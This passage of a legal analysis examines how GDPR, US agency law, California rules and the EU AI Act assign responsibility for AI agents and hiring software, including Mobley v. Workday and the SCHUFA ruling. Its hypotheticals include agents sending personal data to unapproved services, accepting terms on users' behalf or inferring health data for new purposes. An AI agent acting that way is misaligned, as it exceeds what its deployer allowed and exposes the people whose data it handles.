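A case with no controller or processor can easily gain one if personal data become involved. A question about a dialysis clinic's opening hours contains no personal data, but it reveals something about an employee if it is sent from an account in her name. The Council of Europe, a 46-member organisation separate from the EU, is preparing guidelines on language models under its own data protection treaty. According to *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (Rijo, 2026), the draft of 26 August 2026 includes a warning that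 a system may process personal data in intermediate steps even if none appears in the first input or the final output.

The row for the hosted agent is also less certain than the comparison with a travel agency suggests. In the Board's own travel example, the agency, the airline and the hotel chain are three separate controllers, each using customers' data for its own activities. The difference may be that this agency sells to its own customers, while the Spanish one works for an employer. But in the Board's example of accountants, they become controllers when they decide for themselves what data they need, and a vendor whose agent makes that choice at least somewhat resembles them.

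The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has been more tentative. Its January 2026 report lists the difficulty of settling controller and processor responsibilities along the supply chain among the new risks of agentic AI. One company may supply the language model, another the software that coordinates the steps, and others the memory and the tools. The trade association techUK, summarising the report, notes that roles may be harder to work out when several companies provide parts of one system. The ICO also found that design choices, such as which data and tools a system can reach, affect how the law applies. The report is expressly not guidance, as Covington's blog Inside Privacy points out, and it has no equivalent of the Spanish list. British courts may take *Russmedia* into account but are not bound by it.

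### When the vendor uses the data for itself

The vendor of the trip-planning agent might keep a copy of each exchange. If it does so to let the agent remember that an employee prefers aisle seats, it is acting for the customer and is a processor. If it uses the same copy to train a model that it sells to everybody, it is pursuing its own purpose, so Article 28(10) of the GDPR treats it as a controller for the training, and it has broken the law by going beyond its instructions. The Board's Guidelines 07/2020 give a similar example, in which a marketing agency under contract as a processor also uses its client's customer database for other purposes and becomes a controller for that use.

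A vendor doesn't become a controller just by making money from its service, because being paid doesn't count as a purpose of its own. Uses that serve both the vendor and the customer are harder to classify. A vendor that adapts a model to one customer's documents, on that customer's instructions and for that customer alone, is still acting on the customer's behalf. But training on all customers' exchanges to "improve the service" benefits each customer a little and the vendor much more.

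Security has the same ambiguity. A processor must protect the data it handles, so scanning a customer's logs for intruders is part of its job. Pooling all customers' logs to build a better detection product looks more like the processor's own purpose. The AEPD lists retraining and security among the purposes that may be unrelated to the original controller's. It accepts that such uses can be lawful, but expects the customer to check the vendor's terms, the legal basis and the risk to the people concerned before handing over the data.

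*Russmedia* may expose the vendor to liability for more than the training. If a vendor's terms let it reuse whatever customers put into the agent, an injured person could argue that the vendor was processing the data for its own purposes, and was a joint controller, from the moment it collected them. Covington's Inside Privacy account of the ruling describes the marketplace's reuse terms as evidence of its "decisive influence" over the publication. The vendor would answer that Russmedia published the data to the whole internet, whereas a company's exchange with its software is private. That distinction seems fair for the hosting of the data, but it would not help the vendor defend the training.

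Developers also begin training before they have any customers, using text from the web that they collect themselves or pay others to collect. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026) again call for a case-by-case analysis of whether each organisation involved is a controller, a joint controller or a processor.

Becoming a controller does not make the use lawful. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which leads the EU's supervision of many large technology companies, addressed this in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026). Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that users' agents could access. The Commission told them that this would breach the GDPR and obtained commitments not to do it. It was particularly concerned about the other people in the conversations, who are unlikely to know that an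 agent is reading their messages.

### When the agent chooses who receives the data

In the examples so far, a person or company chose each recipient, at least in outline. Suppose instead that a company tells its agent only to arrange the trip. The agent finds a booking site that nobody at the company has heard of and sends it the employee's name, travel dates and passport number. The controller should have decided who gets access to the data, because that is an essential means, but no person chose this site.

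Regulators hold the company responsible anyway. The AEPD treats an agent as one of the means a controller selects, and its degree of autonomy as the controller's design decision. The options range from an agent that proposes steps for a human to carry out to one that acts while a human watches. The British regulator, the ICO, concedes in *Data protection and privacy risks* that developers and deployers do not fully control how such systems behave. But they do control whether to deploy them and how much risk to accept, and the ICO considers it essential to identify one or more controllers. According to the Council of Europe's draft, as quoted by Rijo, calling a system an agent "should neither displace nor dilute or alter roles and responsibilities".

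Older law supports this well. If a marketing department chooses the customers, data and channels for a campaign with considerable independence, the Board still treats the company as the controller. It presumes that employees who use data in the course of the company's activities do so under the company's control, unless they take the data for their own purposes, such as starting a rival business. An AI agent has no legal existence apart from the companies behind it, so this exception could not make the agent a controller. In a 2018 case, the CJEU held that a Jehovah's Witnesses community was a joint controller of the notes its members took when preaching from door to door. The community had organised and coordinated the preaching, and the Court did not require proof of written instructions about the data.

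The Board's wording on essential means refers to categories of recipients, so a company that approves "hotels and booking sites in the destination city" has arguably decided who gets access, and the agent has only picked the specific hotel or site. On that reading, many cases where nobody seems to have decided are ordinary delegation.

The difficulty returns when the agent leaves the approved categories or finds a new use for the data. The ICO expects that more capable agents may seek out new personal information or use what they hold for a new purpose. If an agent planning trips starts to infer an employee's health from her hotel requests and uses this to choose her flights, the software has chosen the purpose, a decision the Board always reserves to the controller. A regulator can say that the company "determined" that purpose only in the sense that it chose to run a system that might do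 this. That is a defensible way to decide who should bear the risk, but it does not establish who chose the purpose.

Asking who accepted the risk also fails to separate the deployer from the vendor, since both did. If the vendor hosts the agent and the agent sends data somewhere the deployer never approved, the deployer could argue that the vendor went beyond its instructions and became a controller under Article 28(10). The vendor could reply that a malfunction is not a purpose of its own, and that an instruction such as "arrange the trip" was broad enough to cover what the agent did. The wording of the article gives both arguments some support. *Fashion ID* favours treating the deployer as a controller either way, because the deployer chose the tool, but under joint control a court would still have to decide how much responsibility each company bears.

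Assigning roles operation by operation is also hard in practice. The AEPD notes that a small variation, such as a delayed response from one service, can change the steps an agent takes, so the same request may involve different recipients each time. Yet it expects controllers to document the data flows, identify each third party and its role, and tell people about any additional recipients. It also warns that an agent might accept a website's terms in exchange for access, and so give consent on a user's behalf or create a relationship with a new controller. A company that lets its agent choose services freely may have to revise its documents after every run.

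The measures that regulators recommend make the hard case much rarer. The AEPD suggests lists of permitted services. The Council of Europe's draft calls for an inventory of every model, tool and data flow, credentials that the controller can revoke without delay, and human review before significant or irreversible actions. A company that does all this has decided who receives the data, but its agent has less of the autonomy the company bought it for. Some of the people the ICO consulted objected that restricting access to data and tools would significantly limit what agents can do. Whether the agent's choice also counts as an automated decision about a person, under Article 22 of the GDPR, is a separate question.

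Holding the deployer responsible works less well when the deployer is a private individual. The GDPR does not apply to what people do purely for their own household, and the AEPD's guidance leaves domestic use aside. If someone connects an agent to her personal mailbox and the agent forwards her friends' messages to a service it chose, she may have no GDPR duties to those friends. The vendor is the obvious candidate for controller, even though it did not choose the service and may not have known the messages existed.

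## Legal agent or tool: the common law and the Workday case

If a broker sells a house as the owner's legal agent, a deal she makes within her authority binds the owner. Companies now give similar work to AI systems, but American common law rejects the claim that the software itself is a legal agent. A separate claim, easily confused with the first, is that the company supplying the software is a legal agent of its customer. This second claim is central to a lawsuit that a rejected job applicant brought in 2023 against Workday, which sells personnel software.

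### Four elements, and a rule about instruments

Section 1.01 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency requires four things:

- the principal shows that she wants another person to act for her
- that person acts on her behalf
- that person is subject to her control
- that person agrees, either in words or by getting on with the job

The test is conjunctive in form, since all four have to be present. But control comes in degrees, and agency needs less of it than employment does. In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026), a research fellow at New York University's law school, cites a federal appeals court that in 2020 contrasted the "minimal level of control" behind agency with the far more intrusive control that makes an agent an employee. Chang also quotes the Restatement's commentary, under which a principal may lack any right to control an agent's professional judgement. A lawyer is her client's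 agent even though the client has no say in how she questions a witness. But the client can give her instructions along the way, for example to accept a settlement offer. Under the commentary, this power to give interim instructions distinguishes a principal from a customer who buys a service.

Since only persons can be agents, a computer program fails the test regardless of control. Under a comment to § 1.04, programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", and a malfunction has the same legal consequences for the user as the malfunction of any other instrument, even if neither the designer nor the user anticipated it. In 2006 the drafters limited this to programs "at present", which left room for a later edition to change it.

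The instrument rule can leave the user worse off than agency law would. If a human buyer spends far more than his principal allowed, the principal can sometimes refuse the deal because the buyer had no authority and the seller had no good reason to think he did. An instrument has no authority to exceed, so a company whose purchasing software orders ten thousand chairs instead of ten would have to rely on other rules, perhaps the contract rules on mistakes that the other side should have noticed.

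In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal in February 2024, the airline tried to avoid responsibility for its chatbot. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that he could buy a ticket straight away and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page of the website contradicted this, and the airline refused to pay. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, plus interest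 and fees. The decision binds no other court and does not rest on the American Restatement, but the instrument rule would have led to the same result.

A 2025 California law bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. They can still contest causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault.

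American e-commerce law calls some software an "agent", but that does not make it a legal agent. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that initiates an action or responds to records without human review at the time. The Act prevents people from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, but only if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Baker McKenzie notes that this leaves courts to decide when attribution is appropriate. They must look to other law for the answer, and the instrument rule is an obvious candidate.

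That rule holds the user responsible without excusing the supplier. Baker McKenzie describes a case where an online marketplace sued the developer of an AI browser agent that worked through customers' accounts. If the software were only the customer's tool, the customer's permission to use the site would seem to cover it. The trial court did not accept that an AI agent necessarily inherits this permission, and it issued an injunction against the developer. The injunction is on hold during an appeal.

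### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has a finance degree and suffers from anxiety and depression. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software to collect and screen applications, and that he was rejected every time. Once, he applied at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers, under federal laws against race, age and disability discrimination.

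Those laws apply to employers and employment agencies, and they define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. A finding of agency normally makes the principal liable for what the agent did. Under these statutes it also puts the agent under the employer's own duties, so an applicant can sue the agent directly.

The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because it did not support any theory under which the statutes covered Workday, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. He filed a fuller complaint a month later, and on 12 July Judge Rita Lin allowed part of it to proceed. She held in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that a third party may be liable as an employer if the employer has delegated to it a function that employers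 traditionally exercise. She found that rejecting applicants is such a function and that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers had delegated it to Workday.

Judge Lin took this test from older discrimination cases. In one, a company that administered retirement benefits used mortality tables that led to higher payments for men. The appeals court looked at the function the employer had handed over, not at whether the administrator had used a machine. Judge Lin reasoned that if software made a difference, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation.

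She did not extend this to every supplier. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort people by birthdate and discards everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's vendor is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire. An email provider that delivers the rejections is not an agent either. Mobley alleged that Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than applying the employer's criteria "in a rote way".

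The alleged agent throughout is the company, Workday, Inc. No ruling in the case gives software a legal role, although Judge Lin wrote of delegating functions to "an automated agent" and headlines about the case tend to describe the algorithm as the agent. The software matters as evidence of what the company does for its customers.

Workday relied on *Miller v. Maxwell's*, a 1993 decision in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to hold individual supervisors liable as agents. The court reasoned that an employer facing liability will control its own supervisors, so there is little need to sue them too. Judge Lin answered that nobody had alleged that employers had such tight control over Workday or its tools, so a claim against Workday would not be redundant. She also asked Workday's lawyers about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool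 that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers who buy it don't know it does this. The lawyers conceded that an employer would have to know in order to be liable for intentional discrimination, so it appeared that nobody would be liable unless the vendor counted as an agent.

That is a reasonable way to distinguish *Miller*, but it fits poorly with the Restatement, under which a lack of control counts against agency. Judge Lin did not cite the Restatement in the order. Her test depends on what the employer handed over, and an employer can hand over a function without keeping any control over how the other party performs it.

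In the same order, Judge Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it finds candidates as well as screening them. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed. Those claims allege that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whatever its author intended. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the order does not establish how Workday's software behaves.

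### From one applicant to a collective

In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective, which applicants aged forty or over could choose to join. Workday had objected that the collective had no members, because Workday does not recommend anyone and its AI cannot reject an applicant without some involvement by the employer. One of its tools, Candidate Skills Match, extracts the skills from a job posting and from an application and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Judge Lin replied in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that taking part in a decision covers more than automatic rejection, and that an applicant scored "low" could count as someone Workday had declined to recommend.

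The judge left the parties to agree on whether a "fair" or "good" rating also counts. She kept the spreadsheet distinction, so applicants whom an employer screened only on its own criteria are outside the collective, even if Workday's platform did the filtering.

Reports of the case often give 1.1 billion as the size of the collective. That is Workday's figure for all the applications rejected through its software in the period, and Judge Lin pointed out that it did not reflect the limits in the collective's definition.

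A second dispute concerned HiredScore, a company whose AI features score and surface candidates for recruiters. Workday bought it in April 2024, more than a year after Mobley sued, PPC Land reports. Workday wanted the collective to cover only people whom Candidate Skills Match had scored, and called HiredScore "a separate product, built on a wholly separate technology platform", according to the trade publication HR Dive. On 29 July 2025 Judge Lin included the HiredScore features and postponed deciding whether their algorithms differ materially. As Chang describes the order, a customer's applicants stay in the collective unless Workday can show that the customer received no scores or rankings from the software or did not use the AI features in its screening.

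In 2026 the plaintiffs asked for the applicant data that Workday's customers hold on its servers. Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* that the court refused because the data sits in separate, password-protected accounts that Workday's contracts forbid it to access freely. The court also let Workday withhold its bias testing of Candidate Skills Match, because its lawyers had curated the data and used the results to give legal advice. The plaintiffs therefore have to prove what the software did to applicants without two of the most obvious sources of evidence.

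The ruling of 22 June 2026 concerned California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Workday argued that its liability as an agent must depend on its customers' liability. Judge Lin disagreed, relying on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks*, a 2023 decision of the California Supreme Court, and held that an agent is directly liable for its own part in the regulated activity. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that she also found a sufficient link to California because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. Workday denies discriminating. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) quotes its statement that the technology "looks only at job qualifications".

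On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to dissolve the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse the broader classes the plaintiffs now want. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two different companies built the three disputed features, that each customer switches them on and configures them, and that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject. Workday argues that a court could therefore judge agency only job by job. It also says the plaintiffs report the same silence and rejections from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

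The comparison between employers bears on whether the AI caused any harm, while the software's configuration bears on its role. On configuration, Candidate Skills Match falls between Judge Lin's examples. The employer writes the job posting, so in a sense the criteria are its own. But the software works out which skills the posting calls for and how closely an applicant matches them, which is much of what a junior recruiter does when screening CVs. An employer that sets a minimum of five years' experience has made a rule that the software only has to apply, but a requirement like "strong communicator" needs a person or the software to interpret it before it can be applied.

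### Decisional weight

Chang defends Judge Lin's result and tries to give it a firmer foundation. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, backed Mobley's agency theory in 2024 but withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025. The Supreme Court had also ended deference to agencies in *Loper Bright*. Chang argues that the theory survives both changes because it never depended on the EEOC. Congress wrote "agent" into the statute without defining it, and under *Darden*, the insurance agent's case, an undefined term of this kind carries its common-law meaning, which Chang takes to be the definition in § 1.01.

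Three of the four elements of agency are fairly easy to establish. The employer signs a contract and uploads its job postings, the screening serves the employer's hiring, and Workday performs the service. Control is harder because the employer can neither inspect the vendor's decision rules nor supervise them as they run. Chang argues that the law requires only a right to control, whether or not it is used, and that employers keep this right because they can end the contract, disable or reconfigure features, audit the results and override individual decisions. They have given up the moment-to-moment screening. Chang calls this "Functional Control Inversion" and presents it as the reasoning behind Judge Lin's order.

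Some of these powers are weak evidence of control, since any customer can drop a supplier. Reconfiguring a feature or overriding a result is closer to giving interim instructions. But under Judge Lin's test these facts weigh against agency, because the more an employer configures and overrides the software, the more it resembles a spreadsheet. Workday's claim that customers configure everything would therefore help the plaintiffs prove control under § 1.01 but weaken their argument that the employers delegated the decision. A court that adopted Chang's foundation would have to find both enough control for agency and enough delegation to distinguish the software from a spreadsheet, and it is not obvious that many vendors would meet both requirements.

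Chang distinguishes agents from suppliers of tools by decisional weight, or how far a system's output in fact settles the outcome. A system that rejects applicants before any human opens their files has the most weight, while a candidate database that neither scores nor filters has none, so its vendor isn't an agent. HiredScore's recommendations are harder to classify because recruiters review them. Chang argues that if recruiters could reject a recommendation but almost never do, it carries the same weight as an automatic rejection and the vendor is an agent, but not if they treat it as one input among several. Early in a case, plaintiffs could support a claim that the vendor is an agent with the vendor's own advertising, such as a promise to cut screening time by a stated percentage, or with statistics showing that nobody below a certain score gets an interview.

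This seems right about what matters to the applicant, but a low override rate is ambiguous evidence. Suppose the software rates 800 of 1,000 applicants "low" and the recruiter interviews 4 of them, an override rate of 0.5%. If she read all 800 files and agreed with the other 796 ratings, the software gave her good advice. If she never opened those 796 files, the software made the decision. To tell these cases apart, a court would need records of which files she opened and for how long. The employers hold those records, and they would be poor evidence if she had clicked on every file without reading it.

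The test also makes the vendor's status depend on how its customers' recruiters work. Workday could be the agent of an employer whose recruiters are overworked and only a supplier to one whose recruiters are thorough, even if both use identical software. Chang argues that liability should follow the whole family of integrated products, and cites the HiredScore order in support. That addresses differences between products, but not the differences between recruiters behind Workday's argument that a court must judge agency job by job.

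Decisional weight cannot be the whole test either, as one of Chang's examples shows. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and an employer runs the model itself, Chang finds no agency, because the developer never agreed to act for that employer. Even if the model rejected every applicant without human review, the employer alone would be liable.

Chang uses *Walters v. OpenAI* to show the limit of the theory. A journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit and received a false account in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. Within about an hour and a half, the journalist realised it was false. Walters sued for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. On Chang's reading, the journalist chose the prompt and judged the answer, so he still made the decision, whereas Workday's customers allegedly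 handed the decision over. The contrast is a useful illustration but weaker as authority, because the Georgia court was applying defamation law and did not have to decide whether OpenAI was anyone's agent.

Applicants' lawyers do not always rely on agency law. In January 2026, applicants sued Eightfold, another supplier of hiring software, under federal and Californian consumer-report laws. Chang connects this choice to Eightfold's product, which recommends candidates and leaves recruiters to reject them.

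### The case for calling the vendor a contractor

An employer that buys screening software cannot tell the vendor how to train the model or what weight to give a gap in a CV. It pays for a result, which in employment law is characteristic of hiring a contractor. If the vendor is a contractor and not an agent, the federal statutes do not cover it as an "agent". Chang answers that a contractual label does not settle whether somebody is an agent. That is true, but the objection rests on the employer's lack of control and would stand even if the contract had no label.

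Contractors and agents are overlapping groups. An estate agent runs her own business and is also the seller's agent, while a plumber runs his own business but is not his customers' agent. Workday resembles both. Its platform sits on the employer's website, deals with applicants in the employer's name and, according to Mobley, rejects some of them, much as an estate agent deals with buyers for the seller. But Workday also runs one set of products for more than 11,500 organisations, none of which directs its methods. In that respect it is more like the plumber, or a firm that marks aptitude tests for many employers.

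The other objection starts from the rule that agency exists only between persons. Workday, Inc. is a legal person, so this rule does not defeat the claim directly, but the rule that software is an instrument of whoever uses it still could. If the employer is the user, then the employer did the screening with a tool it had bought. This is convincing for a program that the employer installs and runs itself. But if the vendor hosts, updates and operates the service, both companies are using the software at once, and the Restatement's comment does not cover that situation.

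Workday also argued in 2024 that the words "any agent" in the federal statutes only make employers liable for their agents' acts and do not make the agents themselves liable. Judge Lin held that Workday had raised this argument too late and that the statutes' wording weighed against it. The Ninth Circuit did not address outside companies as agents in *Miller* and could take a different view.

California has made these objections harder to use. Under its employment regulations of October 2025, anyone who carries out "a function traditionally exercised by the employer" on the employer's behalf is an agent, even if they act indirectly or an automated decision system does some or all of the work. An agent must still be a person, but the definition omits control. Whether control matters under the statute itself is less certain. In *Raines*, the court held that a business with at least five employees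 can be directly liable as an agent, according to Justia's *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group*. The court left open what role, if any, the employer's control plays, according to Midpage's case summary.

The regulation, Judge Lin's orders and the plaintiffs' latest complaint were hardly independent of one another, though Chang counts them as the work of three independent drafters who converged on one principle. The regulators finished after Judge Lin's 2024 order, in language that Chang says closely tracks it, and the plaintiffs' lawyers were writing for the judge who had already accepted the theory. The regulation still matters because it is law in California. Under it, a vendor could be an agent even if the same facts left it a contractor under § 1.01. And because Judge Lin allowed applicants to rely on California law when a vendor runs its tools from California, the regulation's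 definition may protect people who live and were looking for work in other states.

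## Role tests written for AI: decision-maker or aid, provider or deployer

The Workday case depends on statutes about employers and their agents, and the judge has had to work out how they apply to a company that sells screening software. Europe and California also have tests that lawmakers wrote for automated systems. Some separate systems that make decisions from systems that only help a person decide. Others separate a system's provider, which has the heavier duties, from a company that only deploys it.

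### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR generally forbids decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. It allows them only if the decision is necessary for a contract with her, EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or she has explicitly consented. If a company relies on the contract or on consent, she can ask for a human to step in, give her view and contest the result. She can also demand meaningful information about the logic involved.

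On a literal reading, a company could avoid these rules by having a human take the last step. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, made this much harder. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan and passes the scores to its business customers. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and said its customers made the actual decisions. The Hesse state data protection authority rejected her complaint, and she went to court.

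The CJEU held that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. On the third condition, the German court had found that banks refuse consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. Because the bank "draws strongly" on the score, the Court held that calculating it was itself the decision.

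The Court was worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how the score worked. Boardman and Lölfing conclude in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that the scoring agency must comply with Article 22. The ruling in effect moves the decision back to the scoring step, where no human takes part, so a loan officer who signs the refusals makes no difference if she almost always follows the score.

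This is close to the decisional weight that Chang proposes for hiring software, and it has similar difficulties. "Almost all" sets no numerical threshold. Verfassungsblog (2023) describes the score's status as a decision as less clear than the other elements, and notes that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. In another case, someone would have to prove how they behave. The same score would presumably be a decision at one bank and an aid at another, just as Workday could be one employer's agent and only a supplier to another, and SCHUFA might not know how each bank uses the score.

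A credit score could be the decision-maker for one applicant and an aid for another at the same bank. If the bank rejects low scorers almost automatically but sends high scorers to a loan officer who studies their finances, the score determines the outcome only for the low scorers.

### What counts as human involvement in California

Whether California's rules on automated decisions apply depends partly on the human's role in the decision. The California Privacy Protection Agency adopted the rules in July 2025 under the state's consumer privacy law, and businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover any business that uses "automated decisionmaking technology" for a significant decision about a person, such as one on lending, housing, education, employment or health care. The business must tell people beforehand, explain on request how the technology worked and what the outcome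 was, and let them opt out unless an exception applies.

Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* quotes the definition. The technology must process personal information and use computation "to replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". To replace it "substantially" means to use the output to make a decision without human involvement. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that human involvement has three requirements, and the reviewer has to meet all of them:

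- She knows how to interpret and use the output.
- She reviews the output and other relevant information.
- She has the authority to make or change the decision.

An earlier version, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, which would probably have included a score like SCHUFA's. Many commenters wanted a narrower definition, and the Agency limited the rules to uses with no human involvement, which it regards as higher-risk. It says it may revisit the definition.

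Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* describes the final version as closer to the GDPR's focus on fully automated decisions. That is true of the wording of Article 22, but less true of how the article has been interpreted since SCHUFA. If a trained loan officer with the power to overrule a score reads it alongside the applicant's payslips, the score falls outside the Californian definition, even if she follows it in 98 cases out of 100.

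None of the three requirements concerns how often the reviewer disagrees with the system. A business can show the reviewer's knowledge with a training record and her authority with a job description, so most disputes will probably be about whether she really reviewed anything. A recruiter with 1,000 applications and 30 hours has less than two minutes to review each one. The test can also wrongly discount an active reviewer. If she overrules the system half the time but nobody has taught her what its scores mean, she fails the first requirement, and the business is legally using the technology without human involvement.

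The Agency was more careful about ordinary software, excluding a list of everyday technologies, such as spreadsheets, only if they do not replace human decision-making. A California employer that used Judge Lin's spreadsheet to reject people without human review would have to give notice like any other user of automated decisions.

### The exemption for minor tasks in the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, classification starts from the purpose that the provider states for its system. Annex III lists uses in eight areas, including recruitment, creditworthiness and access to education. A system intended for one of those uses is high-risk unless an exemption applies, and it must meet requirements that include accuracy, risk management and human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) make clear that putting a human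 in the process does not change a system's purpose, so it cannot take the system off the list.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it meets any one of four conditions. The Commission illustrates each of them:

| Condition | Can be exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Ranking the applications, or marking documents as "useful" or "less useful" |
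| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed assessment | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed benefit decisions with earlier ones for quality control | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
| Preparatory task | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending how to decide the case |

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate things such as a person's reliability or performance at work, and most systems that score individuals do this. The Commission gives the example of a tool that checks hiring decisions for departures from company policy. The tool might qualify as detecting patterns, but it loses the exemption if it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conducted the interviews.

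The human step has a limited part in the test because it can help show that the system's task is minor. If staff complete an assessment before the system processes it, that supports a claim that the system only improves their work. But the provider cannot make a ranking tool low-risk by requiring someone to approve the ranking. This is the clearest difference from California, where the same approval, done properly, takes the tool outside the rules.

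The Commission also wants to stop providers from dividing a system into harmless-looking pieces. If several components jointly influence a decision about an individual, it treats them as one system, and it applies the same rule to agents that work through linked actions. Its draft is somewhat inconsistent about agents. One paragraph, read literally, denies the exemption to every component of an agentic system, while another keeps it for procedural components that are genuinely separable and do not feed material into the decision. The second reading makes more sense, since a program that converts applications into text does the same job whether a person or an agent reads the result.

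The provider makes the assessment itself. Burns Media's *EU AI Act Article 6 Annex III High Risk* explains that the provider must document its reasoning and register the system before placing it on the market, and that national authorities can check the assessment afterwards. The public record therefore shows that a provider has claimed the exemption, but no authority has to agree beforehand. Burns Media also notes that courts have said little about what "materially influences the outcome" means, although the Commission interprets all four conditions in light of that phrase. It adds that the guidelines give examples instead of a bright-line rule.

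The guidelines, which the Commission published on 19 May 2026, are still a draft. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the consultation ran until 23 July, and the Commission expects to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The guidelines will not be binding, since only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But a company that departs from them will need to document sound reasons, because the authorities are likely to start from the Commission's interpretation.

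The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the duties for systems on the Annex III list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need a safety assessment by an outside body, the new date is 2 August 2028.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

Most of the duties for a high-risk system fall on its provider, which must assess the risks, write the technical documentation and show that the system conforms to the Act before selling it. A deployer mainly has to use the system as instructed, assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it performs. Under Article 25(1), a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it does any one of the following:

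- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Rebranding is the exception, because it does not make a system more dangerous. The rule makes sense in product law, where customers and authorities look to the company whose name is on the product, but it gives a formal act the same effect as a technical change. The Act also lets the parties to a rebranding agree by contract that the duties stay with the original provider. Data protection law does not let a contract settle the roles in this way.

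A modification is "substantial" if the provider did not plan for it in its original conformity assessment and it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. An employer might substantially modify a high-risk recruitment tool by connecting it to applicants' social media accounts, but almost certainly would not by uploading a new job description. Article 25 covers AI systems, and separate rules with numeric thresholds help determine the duties of companies that develop the underlying models.

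Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that agents strain the Act's assumptions that roles are fixed, that a system has clear boundaries when a company deploys it, and that its risks stay fairly stable. They also argue that agents widen existing gaps between what model providers, system providers and deployers know.

### A general-purpose agent that screens job applicants

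Suppose a logistics company in Hamburg subscribes to a general-purpose AI agent that its vendor sells for office work. A personnel manager connects the agent to the company's job-application mailbox. She tells it to rate every applicant for a supervisor's post from 0 to 100 and to draft a rejection for anyone below 50. A thousand people apply. The company follows the same procedure when hiring for a depot in California, where it does enough business for the state's privacy rules to apply.

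Whether the agent is a decision-maker or an aid depends on the recruiter who works with it, except under the AI Act:

| What the recruiter does | GDPR Article 22 after SCHUFA | California's privacy rules | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every application and departs from the agent's view in 300 cases | Probably an aid | An aid, if she understands the ratings and can overrule them | High-risk |
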